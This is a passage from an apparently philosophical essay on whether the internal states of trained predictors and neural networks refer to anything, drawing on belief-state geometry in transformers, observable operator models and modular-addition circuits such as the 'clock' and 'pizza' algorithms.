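Ried and colleagues say that human scientists might later call one of these variables "mass", but that the agent itself can infer that the variable exists. The second claim seems too generous. An agent may have one node for "heavy" and another for "light", but the researchers put them in the same group, and nothing in the agent's memory marks them as two values of one property.

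They are right about the name, though. Each object in the simulation is a combination of three values. The researchers call one of them "mass", but nothing in the simulation has a mass. If the researchers swapped the names "mass" and "charge" throughout, the agents would learn exactly as before. But a group of nodes still comes to track one of the three values and not the other two, and anyone with the simulation's code can check which. Training established that connection before anyone named it, so a variable can acquire a referent without an observer's help.

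Agreement between procedures is better evidence of a referent. When Drescher's program first creates `[/hp23/tactl]`, its only evidence is the touch, and an interpreter can safely say only that moving to A would produce a touch. Once looking and reaching predict each other, something must explain the agreement, and in the simulated world it is usually an object on B. Agreement still leaves the referent undetermined when two properties always occur together. If all of Ried's heavy objects had also been large, and all the light ones small, the experiments for mass and size would have fallen into one group, and nothing in the agent would have shown which property the group stood for. Her 27 objects rule this out because they include every combination of values, which ordinary training data seldom do.

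If an agent can use a variable to predict new cases correctly, the variable is more than a record of past rewards. These predictions help identify what the variable refers to only if the new cases distinguish between the possible referents. For example, a small, heavy object helps distinguish mass from size.

An invented variable therefore seems to have a referent when some condition in the environment, specifiable without mentioning the variable, explains both why different procedures agree on it and why it works in new cases. Ried's groups of nodes meet this standard. `[/hp23/tactl]` is less clear, because its two readings differ in one situation. In Drescher's world, an object in the robot's grip stays on the left side of the hand as it moves. If the hand is carrying the object towards A, moving to A will produce a touch on the left even though B is still empty. A grip lasts only a few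 time steps, so this would seldom happen in a run. But if the program had learned that a hand holding an object will still register a touch on arrival, its own rules would turn the item on, and "there is an object on B" would misdescribe what the item tracks.

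## Predictive states in sequence models

Ried's simulation contained three properties, so anyone with its code could check which of them a group of nodes tracked. In the theory of sequence prediction, there are cases where such a check would fail, because a predictor's internal state can be sufficient for the best possible forecasts even though the individual numbers in it don't represent anything in particular. The smallest example uses only two-by-two tables.

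### Hidden states and beliefs about them

Suppose a machine prints a string of 0s and 1s. It is always in one of two modes, which an observer can't see. In mode 1 it prints a 0 four times out of five, and in mode 2 it prints a 1 four times out of five. At each step it stays in its mode with probability 0.7. This machine is a hidden Markov model, which has a finite set of hidden states, each with fixed probabilities for which symbol it prints and which state comes next. Engineers have long used such models for speech recognition.

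Two tables describe the machine completely, one for each symbol:

T0 = [[0.6, 0.2], [0.1, 0.1]]

T1 = [[0.1, 0.1], [0.2, 0.6]]

The rows are for the current mode and the columns for the next one. For example, the 0.2 in the first row of T0 is the probability that a machine in mode 1 prints a 0 and moves to mode 2.

At the start, the observer gives each mode a probability of 0.5. To find the probability of the string 0, 1, she multiplies the starting vector by T0 and then by T1, and adds up the result:

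(0.5, 0.5) T0 = (0.35, 0.15)

(0.35, 0.15) T1 = (0.065, 0.125)

0.065 + 0.125 = 0.19

The addition at the end amounts to multiplying by a final vector, (1, 1).

In the intermediate result (0.35, 0.15), 0.35 is the probability that the machine printed a 0 and is now in mode 1. Dividing the vector by its total gives (0.7, 0.3), so an observer who has seen a 0 should be 70% confident that the machine is in mode 1. The vector (0.7, 0.3) is her belief state. In general, if her belief state is η and she sees a symbol whose table is T, her new belief state is ηT divided by the sum of its entries. The belief state contains everything from the past that matters for prediction, so two histories that lead to the same belief state also lead to the same forecasts from then on.

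### The same predictions from other numbers

So far, each number in the predictor's state has a plain reading as the probability of a mode. But the arithmetic works just as well without that reading. The matrix S = [[1, 1], [1, −1]] replaces the two numbers of a state with their sum and their difference. If we replace every state w with wS and every table T with S⁻¹TS, then S and its inverse cancel wherever they meet in a product, and the forecasts stay the same. The starting vector becomes (1, 0), the final vector becomes (1, 0), and the tables become

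T0 = [[0.5, 0.2], [0.3, 0.2]]

T1 = [[0.5, −0.2], [−0.3, 0.2]]

Now the string 0, 1 takes the state from (1, 0) to (0.5, 0.2) and then to (0.19, −0.06). The final vector picks out the first entry, so the probability is again 0.19. The −0.06 cannot be the probability of a mode, and the −0.3 in T1 cannot be the probability of moving from one mode to another. Someone who knows S can translate the second entry back into a difference between two probabilities, but the predictor works without this translation, and any other invertible matrix in place of S would give the same predictions.

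Jaeger (2000), in *Observable operator models for discrete stochastic time series*, builds a general theory on this freedom. An observable operator model has one table for each symbol, like a hidden Markov model, but the tables' entries may be negative as long as no string gets a negative probability. Jaeger fixes the final vector at all ones by convention. He proves that two models of the smallest possible size describe the same process exactly when a change of coordinates turns one into the other.

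A change of coordinates can also lead to a second hidden Markov model:

T0 = [[0.625, 0.025], [0.275, 0.075]]

T1 = [[0.075, 0.275], [0.025, 0.625]]

This machine also starts in either mode with probability 0.5, but it prints a 0 only 65% of the time in mode 1 and 35% of the time in mode 2. It gives every string the same probability as the first machine does. Yet after a single 0, an observer who assumes the first machine will be 70% sure of mode 1, while one who assumes the second will be 90% sure. Neither observer could work out which machine they are watching from any amount of output. If a predictor learned from the output alone, nothing would determine whether its state referred to the modes of the first machine or those of the second.

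Jaeger also describes coordinates that need no hidden states at all. He chooses a set of future events and rewrites the model so that each entry of the state is the probability of one of them. For the two-mode process, it is enough to ask whether the next symbol will be a 0 or a 1. The process then has at least four descriptions:

| Coordinates | State at the start | State after a 0 | What the entries are |
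|---|---|---|---|
| First machine | (0.5, 0.5) | (0.7, 0.3) | Probabilities of its modes |
| Second machine | (0.5, 0.5) | (0.9, 0.1) | Probabilities of its modes |
| Sum and difference | (1, 0) | (1, 0.4) | Sum and difference of the first machine's probabilities |
| Next symbol | (0.5, 0.5) | (0.62, 0.38) | Probabilities of a 0 and a 1 |

After a 0, all four give a probability of 0.38 that the next symbol is a 1.

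Littman, Sutton and Singh (2001), in *Predictive Representations of State*, extended this last kind of description to systems that respond to actions. The state becomes a list of predictions of the form "if I do this and then that, I will observe the following". Drescher's synthetic item for the touch at position A was a prediction of this kind, though his program added such items one at a time to signals it already had. Littman and colleagues argue that a state made of predictions is "grounded in data", since a learner can compare each prediction with what happens, which it can't do with a claim about a hidden state. They also show that, for any system that a hidden Markov model with actions can describe, the number of predictions need not exceed the number of hidden states.

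### The probability clock

The two-mode process has too many hidden-state readings, but some processes have none. Jaeger shows that every observable operator model whose state has two entries is equivalent to some hidden Markov model. Some models with three entries have no such equivalent, and his example is a process he calls a "probability clock".

The clock prints a's and b's, and its state is a point in three-dimensional space. Each time it prints an a, the point turns by one radian (about 57 degrees) around a fixed axis, and all its coordinates shrink by half. Each time it prints a b, it returns to the start. Jaeger's formula gives the probability of another a after any unbroken run of a's:

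| a's since the last b | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of another a | 0.55 | 0.40 | 0.31 | 0.37 | 0.73 | 0.79 | 0.60 | 0.44 |

The probability falls, rises and falls again as the point goes round. A full turn takes about 6.28 steps, so the pattern nearly repeats, but never exactly.

No hidden Markov model with finitely many states can produce this process. In such a model, an observer's belief is a probability distribution over the hidden states. If we draw the possible beliefs as points, they fill a shape with finitely many corners, such as a triangle for three hidden states. Each corner represents certainty about one state. Seeing a symbol must move every point to a point in the same shape, because the updated belief is also a distribution over the hidden states.

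For the clock, the shape would have to surround the axis, and each a would rotate it. The rotation moves the corner farthest from the axis to a new point at the same distance, which must also belong to the shape. This new point must be a corner too, because a point between two others can't be farther out than both of them. Each further a produces another corner. One radian is not a rational fraction of a full turn, so the corner never lands on an earlier one. The shape would therefore need infinitely many corners, which rules out every polygon but allows a disc.

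If the angle is a rational fraction of a turn, a finite hidden Markov model exists but may be very large. For a rotation of one degree, it would need at least 360 hidden states to match the operator model, which uses three numbers.

Jaeger's original starting point doesn't work for every angle. In *An improved probability clock* (Jaeger, 2012), he reports that a colleague, Mingjie Zhao, had found angles at which the model produced negative "probabilities". The one-radian clock works, and a different starting point fixes the others.

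Models learned from data have the same weakness. Jaeger's paper demonstrates his learning method, which needs only counting and some matrix algebra, on the string abbbaaaabaabbbabbbbb. The learned state has two entries, intended as the probabilities of a and b as the next letter. If we start from the letter frequencies in the string, 0.4 and 0.6, and feed the learned model the letters b, a, b, a, it gives b a probability of about −0.04 of coming next. Twenty letters are very little data, but more data would not guarantee valid probabilities in general. According to *Norm Observable Operator Models* (Zhao and Jaeger, 2009), no algorithm can determine for every model whether it will ever produce a negative value. A hidden Markov model can't produce one, because all its entries are probabilities. The hidden-state reading is therefore useful to a designer even when the process doesn't require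 it.

### Belief geometry in trained transformers

Nobody designs the internal states of a neural network trained to predict the next symbol, but the theory suggests what they should contain. If the network predicts as well as possible, its activations must distinguish histories that lead to different belief states. Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, tested this on transformers, the type of network behind most language models. At each position in a text, a transformer keeps a list of numbers called the residual stream, which every layer reads and adds to.

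The first process, Mess3, has three hidden states and three symbols, A, B and C. At each step it stays in its state with probability 0.9, or moves to each of the other two with probability 0.05. It then prints the symbol that matches its current state with probability 0.85, or each of the other two with probability 0.075. An observer who has seen only an A should give the three states probabilities of 0.85, 0.075 and 0.075. If a B follows, these become about 0.36, 0.59 and 0.05. Because the three probabilities add up to one, they can be drawn as a point in a triangle, where each corner represents certainty about one state. Each symbol maps the pattern of possible beliefs to a smaller, distorted copy of itself, and repeating this for every string of symbols gives a fractal.

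Shai and colleagues trained a small transformer, with four layers and 64 numbers in its residual stream, to predict the next symbol. They then calculated the correct belief state for every input and used linear regression to fit a probe that predicts it from the model's activations. The probe has the form b ≈ Wa + c, where a is the 64 activations, b is the three probabilities in the belief state, and W and c are the fitted constants. When applied to the final layer's activations, the probe reproduced the fractal with a mean squared error of about 0.0004.

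A flexible enough probe can fit almost any pattern, so the researchers ran controls. When they fitted the probe on a fifth of the inputs, it still worked on the remaining four fifths. When they shuffled the belief states among the inputs, the probe mapped every input to the middle of the triangle. The fractal also emerged gradually during training, so it was not simply a product of the network's architecture.

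The Mess3 result could have a simpler explanation, however. In this process, the belief state is a linear function of the probabilities that the next symbol is A, B or C. A linear probe would therefore recover the same fractal from a network that represented only those probabilities.

The second process, Random–Random–XOR, lets us distinguish between the two explanations. It repeatedly outputs two random bits followed by a third, which is 1 if exactly one of the first two is 1. Suppose a predictor has determined that the latest bit is the first in its group. That bit doesn't help predict the second, which is random, but the predictor must store it to predict the third.

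This process has 36 belief states, and many of them give the same forecast for the next symbol. Shai and colleagues measured the distance between the transformer's representations of each pair of belief states. They report that the theoretical distances between belief states accounted for 95% of the variation in these measurements (R² = 0.95), while distances between next-symbol forecasts accounted for only 31%. The transformer had therefore kept distinctions that mattered only for later symbols.

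The linear probe recovered these belief states only from the activations of all layers combined. Accurate prediction doesn't require a linear representation of them, since a hand-built transformer solved the same task perfectly without one. The linear form is therefore a finding about what training produces.

The fit is evidence that the network represents the arrangement of the points, up to a linear transformation, but not that it represents the particular hidden states in the researchers' program. The researchers fit W to the data, so W absorbs any linear change of coordinates. In the two-mode process, one W recovers (0.7, 0.3) after a 0, and a different W would recover (0.9, 0.1) equally well. Mess3 also has other generators with three hidden states and different probabilities. Their triangles would fit the same activations, so the corners drawn around the points depend on which generator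 the researcher chooses. Shai and colleagues note that infinitely many hidden Markov models generate any such process, and they expect networks to learn the geometry of a minimal one. But both two-mode machines are minimal, so minimality doesn't pick out a single model.

Shai and colleagues also did not intervene on the activations, and they say they had not tested whether the network uses this representation to update its beliefs.

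### Training on processes without finite hidden-state models

A network whose states always followed the hidden states of a generator would have nothing to learn from processes like the probability clock. In *Neural networks leverage nominally quantum and post-quantum representations*, Riechers, Elliott and Shai (2025) trained networks on three such processes and on Mess3. They used transformers and three kinds of recurrent network, which read one symbol at a time and carry a state forward. Each of the sixteen networks had four layers of 64 units and learned from strings of eight symbols.

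The Bloch Walk process has four symbols and a state that is a point in a disc. The point starts at the centre, the first symbol moves it in one of four directions, and later symbols move it around inside the disc. The name comes from physics, where the same mathematics describes repeated measurements of a single quantum bit. No finite hidden Markov model generates the process, but an operator model can, using a state of three numbers, one of which is fixed. The second process, FRDN, has a state with four entries and a quantum description with three levels. The third, Moon, has a state with three entries, and neither a finite hidden Markov model nor a finite quantum system can generate it. Labels such as "quantum" only classify the smallest mathematical model that would produce the strings, and nothing in the data or the networks was physically quantum.

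Riechers and colleagues fitted a linear probe to the activations from all the layers. They compared the angles between pairs of theoretical states with the angles between the recovered states to measure how much of the geometry the probe recovered. R² was between 0.99 and 1.00 for Mess3, Bloch Walk and Moon, in both the transformer and one of the recurrent designs. The belief states of a conventional model that uses only the last three symbols fitted much worse, with R² between 0.42 and 0.56 for Bloch Walk and 0.36 for Moon. Untrained networks also fitted poorly. For Bloch Walk, the probe's error fell by more than 80% within the first 20 to 40 of 20,000 rounds of training.

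For two of these processes, Bloch Walk and Moon, the result is less surprising than it looks because the next-symbol probabilities determine the state, as they do in Mess3. In Bloch Walk, the probability of each symbol is 0.25 plus or minus about 0.069 times one of the point's two coordinates. A network that forecasts the next symbol accurately must therefore contain the disc, almost undistorted, near its output. FRDN is the stronger test because it has only two symbols, so its next-symbol forecast is a single number, while its state has three numbers that can vary. Riechers and colleagues report a good fit for FRDN too, in all four types of network, but they put it in an appendix and discuss it far less than the disc.

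A finite hidden Markov model is also impossible only for the whole, endless process. A large enough one can reproduce any distribution over strings of eight symbols, if only by using its hidden states to remember everything printed so far. No experiment on such strings can therefore exclude every hidden-state account of a network. Still, the networks could have learned something like a table of recent symbols, but the states that the probe recovered matched the small operator model instead. It would be wrong to say that such a network tracks the probabilities of a few hidden states, because no hidden Markov model with so few states generates the process.

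### From small networks to language models

In these experiments the researchers knew the process because they had written it. Later work has looked for the same geometry under less favourable conditions.

In *Transformers learn factored representations*, Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues (2026) ran five processes side by side, three of the Mess3 type and two Bloch Walks. They merged the five outputs into a single symbol with 432 possible values, so the data didn't identify which part of a symbol came from which process. A single state for the whole system would need 242 dimensions, while five separate states need only ten in total. During training, the number of dimensions needed to account for 95% of the variation in the transformer's activations fell to about ten, and the activations represented the five states along directions at right angles to each other. A network wide enough to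 hold all 242 dimensions gave similar results.

This is better evidence about referents than a good fit for one process. Coordinates within a single state are arbitrary, but the division into five parts came from the network and corresponds to five parts of the generator. So we have a reason to connect one group of dimensions with the first process and another with the second, even if no single number in a group stands for anything. According to the paper, each part's state corresponds one to one with the forecast for that part's next output, so these processes can't show whether the network also kept information that mattered only for symbols after the next one.

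Large language models have not trained on such processes, but they can pick up patterns from a prompt. Balcells, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context*, gave six openly available models strings of 20,000 letters generated by 40 hidden Markov models, 30 of which they designed for the study. After 15,000 letters, linear probes recovered the correct belief states with an R² between 0.83 and 0.99 at the best layer for each combination of model and process. The probes found information beyond the next-letter forecast for processes whose belief states contain it, but not for Mess3, whose belief states don't.

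Unlike Shai and colleagues in 2024, Balcells and colleagues also intervened on the activations. They used two methods to overwrite the part that the probe had identified, and with both, the model's forecasts remained about as good as before. When they put in an unrelated belief state instead, the forecasts became much worse. The models therefore used this information, but not all of it. Their forecasts were typically about as accurate as those of a model that uses only the last three to five letters, and for most combinations of model and process, the researchers could read a better forecast from the activations than the model gave.

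Ordinary text is harder to study because nobody knows the process that generates it, so nobody can calculate the correct belief states. *Finding Belief Geometries with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) starts from the activations instead. It uses a sparse autoencoder, a second network that represents activations with a few features from a large set, and searches for groups of features that together form a triangle or its higher-dimensional equivalent. But features can also form such a shape when each covers a different range of one ordinary variable, without representing a mixture of possibilities. Only one group passed both a prediction test and an intervention test, and the paper describes even that result as preliminary.

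### Whether the whole state refers

A defender of reference could accept all this and reply that it applies only to the separate numbers. On this view, the state as a whole still stands for a probability distribution over everything that may come next. Moving the zero line of longitude changes a ship's coordinates without changing its position, and the state might likewise refer to something even though its coordinates are arbitrary.

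The mathematics supports much of this reply. Jaeger constructs, for each possible history, a function that gives the probability of every continuation, and shows that any smallest model of the process is a relabelling of these functions. For his clock, the three entries of the state can be the probabilities that the next letters are aa, that they are ab, and that the next letter is b, which start at about 0.22, 0.33 and 0.45. Riechers and colleagues observe that their vectors always correspond to a distribution over futures but aren't always distributions over hidden variables. *Beliefs in feedback* (2026) points out that predictive state representations define a state by what it predicts, without postulating anything behind the data. Sutton and Tanner (2004) wanted to go further, and presented their work on networks of predictions as a step towards representing all knowledge of the world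 in predictive terms.

So if a mathematical object can be a referent, as the number three is for a Lisp expression, it would be wrong to say that the whole state has no referent. But the distribution might be the one that the predictor computes from its state. In that case the state can never be wrong, and calling the distribution its referent only renames what the procedures do with the state. The distribution might instead be the one that the process really has after this history, and then the state can be wrong. For example, if a badly trained network gives a 1 a probability of 0.5 after the first 0 from the two-mode machine, it is mistaken, because the correct value is 0.38.

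The second version is the better account of reference, but it needs a process with definite probabilities. A simulation has them because someone wrote them into the code, but it is less clear what they would be for ordinary text. Most long passages occur only once, so we can't count how often each continuation follows. We could imagine a population of writers who might have produced the passage, but the right forecast would then depend on which writers we included.

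New inputs raise a similar problem. *Small transformers track Bayesian evidence for latent common causes* (2026) uses the same theory to work out which histories an ideal predictor would treat alike, but notes that this analysis doesn't predict how a trained network will generalise to held-out sequences. Two networks could agree on every training history and differ on a new one, so a distribution over futures inferred from the training data may not be what either network's state tracks on new inputs.

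The state of the probability clock could also be read as standing for a fact about the past, because it depends only on how many a's the clock has printed since the last b. These counts correspond one-to-one with distributions over futures, so no probe could distinguish the two readings. An intervention couldn't either, because changing the state to match a different count also changes it to match a different distribution over futures.

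We need a theory of content to decide whether the state refers to the count of past letters or to the letters that will follow, and the theories seem to disagree. If a state refers to what causes it, the count is the better candidate, because past letters produced the state and future ones did not. If it refers to what training selected it to track, as teleosemantics holds, the case for future letters is stronger, since the network was rewarded only for its forecasts. But those forecasts were accurate because the count was correct, so a teleosemanticist would still have to say which of the two the state was selected for. The same problem arises in the dispute over whether a frog's visual state represents flies or small dark moving things, except that here the two candidates always occur together.

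## Networks trained on modular addition

Researchers studying modular addition worked out what the numbers inside a trained network were by finding the procedure that used them. In the belief-state experiments, researchers had started from a theory of what a good predictor should store and then looked for it, but those studying modular addition had no such theory.

Modular addition works like adding hours on a clock, where three hours after 10 o'clock is 1 o'clock because the count starts again after 12. With a modulus of 113, the numbers, called residues, run from 0 to 112, and 113 is subtracted from any sum of 113 or more, so 100 + 20 gives 7. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a small transformer on this task. It takes two numbers and an equals sign as input and outputs a score for each of the 113 possible answers.

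The network receives no information about the size or order of the numbers. Each number is one of 113 separate symbols, and each symbol has a list of 128 adjustable values, called its embedding. An attention layer moves information from the two symbols to the equals sign. A layer of 512 neurons follows. Each neuron computes a weighted sum of its inputs, then outputs the sum if it is positive and zero otherwise.

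Nanda and colleagues trained the network on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs. It soon memorised these but kept failing on the rest. After about 10,000 rounds of training, its accuracy on the other pairs rose to nearly 100%, so it had evidently found some method of adding. Researchers call this delayed generalisation grokking.

### How the network adds

The embeddings were periodic. A Fourier transform, which splits a pattern into regular waves, showed that only six of the 56 possible frequencies had more than negligible amplitude. Later parts of the network used five of those six: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. A wave of frequency 14 completes 14 cycles as the input goes from 0 to 113. A cosine and a sine wave of the same frequency together give each number a point on a circle.

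For a frequency k, let w = 2πk/113, so that the number a sits at the angle wa. The network combines two such points according to the standard identities

cos(w(a+b)) = cos(wa) cos(wb) − sin(wa) sin(wb)

sin(w(a+b)) = sin(wa) cos(wb) + cos(wa) sin(wb)

It then scores each candidate answer c with

cos(w(a+b−c)) = cos(w(a+b)) cos(wc) + sin(w(a+b)) sin(wc)

This score is highest when c is the correct answer, because the angle is then zero or a whole number of turns. The network adds up the scores from its five frequencies.

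Several measurements and interventions support this account. The weights that turn the neurons' activity into scores consist almost entirely of ten directions, a cosine and a sine for each of the five frequencies. Along each direction, the predicted wave in a + b accounted for 93% to 98% of the variation in the neurons' activity. When Nanda and colleagues deleted any one of the five frequencies from the output, the network's error became much larger, while deleting everything except those five reduced the error by 70%. When they removed the ten directions from the neurons' activity, the network did worse than if it had given every answer the same probability.

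In a similar test on earlier stages of training, deleting the five frequencies damaged the network's answers from about round 1,400 onward, even for pairs it had memorised. The network was therefore relying on the circles thousands of rounds before this showed in its answers to new pairs.

### Five plus four with a modulus of seven

A modulus of 7 is small enough to work through by hand. At frequency 1, neighbouring numbers are 360/7 ≈ 51.4 degrees apart, so 5 is at 257.1 degrees and 4 is at 205.7 degrees. Their coordinates are:

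| Number | Cosine | Sine |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | −0.22 | −0.97 |
| 4 | −0.90 | −0.43 |

The identities give, up to rounding,

cosine of the sum: (−0.22)(−0.90) − (−0.97)(−0.43) = −0.22

sine of the sum: (−0.97)(−0.90) + (−0.22)(−0.43) = 0.97

These are the coordinates of the angle for 9, which is 462.9 degrees, or one full turn plus 102.9 degrees. The number 2 is at the same angle. The next table lists the score of every candidate, first at frequency 1 and then at the other two frequencies possible with a modulus of 7.

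| Candidate c | Frequency 1 | Frequency 2 | Frequency 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.22 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.5 |
| 1 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −0.5 |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| 3 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −0.5 |
| 4 | −0.22 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.5 |
| 5 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.5 |
| 6 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.5 |

One frequency is enough to pick out 2, but 1 and 3 score fairly close to it. With a modulus of 113 and a single frequency, the correct answer would score only about 0.0015 higher than the next best. More frequencies help because each frequency's circle puts different numbers next to the correct one.

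### What relabelling leaves unchanged

Suppose someone replaces every number a by 3a, still with a modulus of 7:

| a | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3a | 0 | 3 | 6 | 2 | 5 | 1 | 4 |

In addition modulo 7, multiplying every number by 3 turns 5 + 4 = 2 into 1 + 5 = 6, which is also true. Every other addition fact stays true too, because 3a + 3b = 3(a + b). An interpreter who knew only which internal states combine to give which others could identify the state for 0, since adding it changes nothing, but she could not tell the state for 1 from the state for 3. A theory that identifies a state's meaning with its conceptual role would not distinguish them either.

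This relabelling turns the circle for frequency 1 into the circle for frequency 3. The number 5 sits at 51.4 degrees on the frequency-3 circle, where 1 sits on the frequency-1 circle. The same point therefore stands for different numbers on the two circles, but the arithmetic is identical. The task also doesn't favour any particular frequency. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) analyses a simpler network with a modulus of 23 and finds that frequencies compete within each neuron early in training. Which one wins depends on the neuron's random starting values.

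To find out what a point stands for, the interpreter has to follow its connections to the inputs and outputs. If the symbol "5" puts the network at 51.4 degrees, and a result at 51.4 degrees gives the output "5" the highest score, the point stands for whatever "5" stands for. The researchers made that symbol stand for the number five, much as chemists gave LUNAR's `RB` its meaning. If they had relabelled it "1" and changed the other labels to match, the sums the network learned from would still have been correct.

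Ordinary addition doesn't have this ambiguity. The number 1 is the only positive whole number that isn't the sum of two positive whole numbers, so a reader with a complete list of addition facts could identify 1, then 2 as 1 + 1, and so on. The ambiguity comes from the symmetry of modular addition, and would arise for a person or a calculator as much as for a neural network.

How researchers label the numbers can greatly affect what they find in a network. Earlier researchers looked for waves in networks trained on modular multiplication and found nearly every frequency, which suggested a different and less interpretable method. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) traces this result to the wrong labels. With a modulus of 7, every number except 0 is a power of 3. For example, 5 is 3⁵ and 4 is 3⁴. Multiplying 5 by 4 means adding the exponents to get 9, then subtracting 6 because the powers repeat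 every six steps. The answer is 3³, which is 6, the remainder when 20 is divided by 7. When each number is labelled by its exponent, only a few frequencies remain, and they show that the network is adding on circles. A network that adds on a circle with six points could therefore be adding with a modulus of 6 or multiplying with a modulus of 7, and its internal workings don't show which.

### The clock and the pizza

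Networks can also produce the same answers by different internal procedures. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained two kinds of one-layer transformer to add modulo 59, a standard one and one with attention fixed to give both inputs equal weight. Example networks of both kinds placed the numbers on circles and learned the task perfectly. The standard one added angles, as Nanda's had, a procedure the paper calls the clock. The one with fixed attention used a different procedure, which the paper calls the pizza.

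The pizza algorithm averages the two points instead of adding their angles. On the circle of seven, the midpoint between 5 and 4 lies inside the circle, in the direction of 231.4 degrees. The midpoint of 1 and 1 is in the opposite direction, at 51.4 degrees. All pairs that add up to 2 have their midpoints on this one line through the centre, and every other answer has its own line, so the lines divide the disc into slices. The network must find the right line regardless of which side of the centre the midpoint is on. It can do this with absolute values, which its neurons compute easily, while the clock algorithm has to multiply its inputs.

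The weakness of the pizza is that some midpoints lie very close to the centre. The midpoint of 5 and 4 is 0.90 from the centre, but that of 6 and 3, which also add up to 2, is only 0.22 away, because 6 and 3 are almost opposite each other. The pizza's scores shrink in the same proportion:

score for c = |cos(w(a−b)/2)| cos(w(a+b−c))

The clock's scores lack the first factor, so they don't depend on the distance between the inputs. Zhong and colleagues used this difference to tell the procedures apart. When they reduced the fixed-attention network to a single circle, the pizza formula accounted for 99% of the variation in its scores and the clock formula for only 75%. The network got 33% of the sums right with one circle and 91% with three, because a pair that is nearly opposite on one circle is usually closer together on another.

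Many networks used neither procedure. Of the one-layer transformers that learned the task perfectly, only 34% had circular embeddings. Others had embeddings that formed lines or more complicated curves, which Zhong and colleagues left for later study. *Beyond Neural Collapse* (2026) nevertheless calls the circle a robust regularity and cites their paper as part of its evidence. Zhong and colleagues' strict test for a circle may explain part of the disagreement, but 34% is low enough that finding circles in one network is only weak evidence that another network has them.

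### One algorithm behind the variants

McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, argue that the clock and the pizza carry out the same method in two ways. They compare this method to the Chinese Remainder Theorem, which allows a calculation to be split into smaller ones. Since 91 is 7 × 13, the remainders after division by 7 and by 13 identify any whole number from 0 to 90. If the remainders are 3 and 10, the number must be 10.

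A prime modulus such as 59 can't be split in this way. According to McCracken and colleagues, the networks use an approximate version, in which numbers that are close together on a circle replace numbers with the same remainder. In the table of scores for 5 + 4, the candidates with positive scores at frequency 1 are 1, 2 and 3. At frequency 2 they are 2, 5 and 6, and at frequency 3 they are 0, 2 and 4, so only 2 has a positive score at all three frequencies.

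McCracken and colleagues compared neurons with different frequencies by relabelling the inputs through multiplication, for example replacing a with 3a. After relabelling, neurons from both kinds of transformer and from simpler networks looked alike. In most of the settings they tried, they could replace first-layer neurons with simple waves without making the network less accurate. The number of frequencies grew with the logarithm of the modulus, as their theory predicts.

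This result doesn't show that the clock and the pizza are the same procedure. McCracken and colleagues compare their method to a search algorithm that programmers can implement with different data structures. Much of the same team later went further in *On the geometry and topology of representations* (Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues, 2025), concluding that the pure clock does not occur naturally. They examined hundreds of networks and a clock network published by Zhong and colleagues, and found the pizza's disc in the input to the clock network's neurons too.

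The evidence from Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues supports a narrower conclusion than the one they draw. The two kinds of transformer seem to start in much the same way. But the researchers rate the difference between the two kinds as "very strong" on one of Zhong's measures, which compares how the two inputs affect the scores. The clock formula also accounted for 95% of the variation in the scores of Nanda's network, which would be surprising if that network were a pure pizza.

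Extending the account beyond modular addition has been harder. *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023) generalised Nanda's procedure to other mathematical groups, such as the reorderings of a list. McCracken and colleagues report that other researchers later analysed networks trained on reorderings under identical conditions and found a different mechanism.

### What an intermediate cosine stands for

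The dispute is about how the networks compute cos(w(a+b)). It does not settle whether that number refers to anything or is only a useful intermediate step.

A single cosine is a poor candidate for reference. In the example with a modulus of 7, the cosine for 5 and the cosine for 2 are both −0.22, and only the sine distinguishes 5 from 2. The choice of axes is also arbitrary. In the networks that He and colleagues studied, each neuron's wave has its own starting point, so a neuron need not compute a plain cosine or sine. An activation that refers to its own value can never be wrong, which is a problem for the view that the activation refers to the real number −0.22.

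The cosine and sine together do better. When the modulus is prime, the point they define determines the sum at any frequency. The point can also misrepresent the sum by the standard that training set. If a disturbance moved the point for 5 + 4 from 102.9 to 154.3 degrees, for example, a network with one circle would answer 3 instead of 2. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) describes the network as representing numbers as rotations, which it carries out using sines and cosines. The rotations are best understood as the vehicle and the residues as the content, because the network's input and output symbols stand for residues. The internal arithmetic alone can't show which is the content, since seven rotations combine exactly as seven residues do.

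The point's meaning also goes beyond its role. Each of the five circles in Nanda's network determines the same sum, but each separates it best from different wrong answers, so the circles have the same referent and different roles. Queloz and Beckmann (2026), in *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding*, think this is common in language models, where several partly overlapping representations may carry what we would ordinarily call one concept. The approximate remainder account suggests instead that each circle stands for a different set of likely answers. That seems right for a single neuron, which is active over a range of sums, but a point's position on the circle is more specific than a set of likely answers.

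The pizza's midpoint also carries information that the task doesn't need, because its distance from the centre depends on a − b. A probe could read this information off. If states refer to whatever causes them, a − b is hard to exclude from the midpoint's content. Teleosemantics can exclude it, because training rewarded the network only for correct sums, and the dependence on a − b makes some sums harder to get right.

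*Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* (2025) argues that language models also add numbers using a version of the clock. It conjectures that circles make the calculation robust, since numbers placed along a line would have to be extremely precise. But a circle in a model's activations doesn't show that the model uses it to add. In *Arithmetic in the Wild*, Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) asked Llama-3.1-8B questions such as which month comes six months after August. The model's representations of the months form a circle, yet it first adds 6 and 8 to get 14, using waves with periods such as 2, 5 and 10, and then converts 14 to February. The intermediate state stands for the number 14, but an interpreter who looked for a referent only in the calendar would conclude that it stands for nothing, because there is no fourteenth month.

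## Board positions in a network trained on Othello moves

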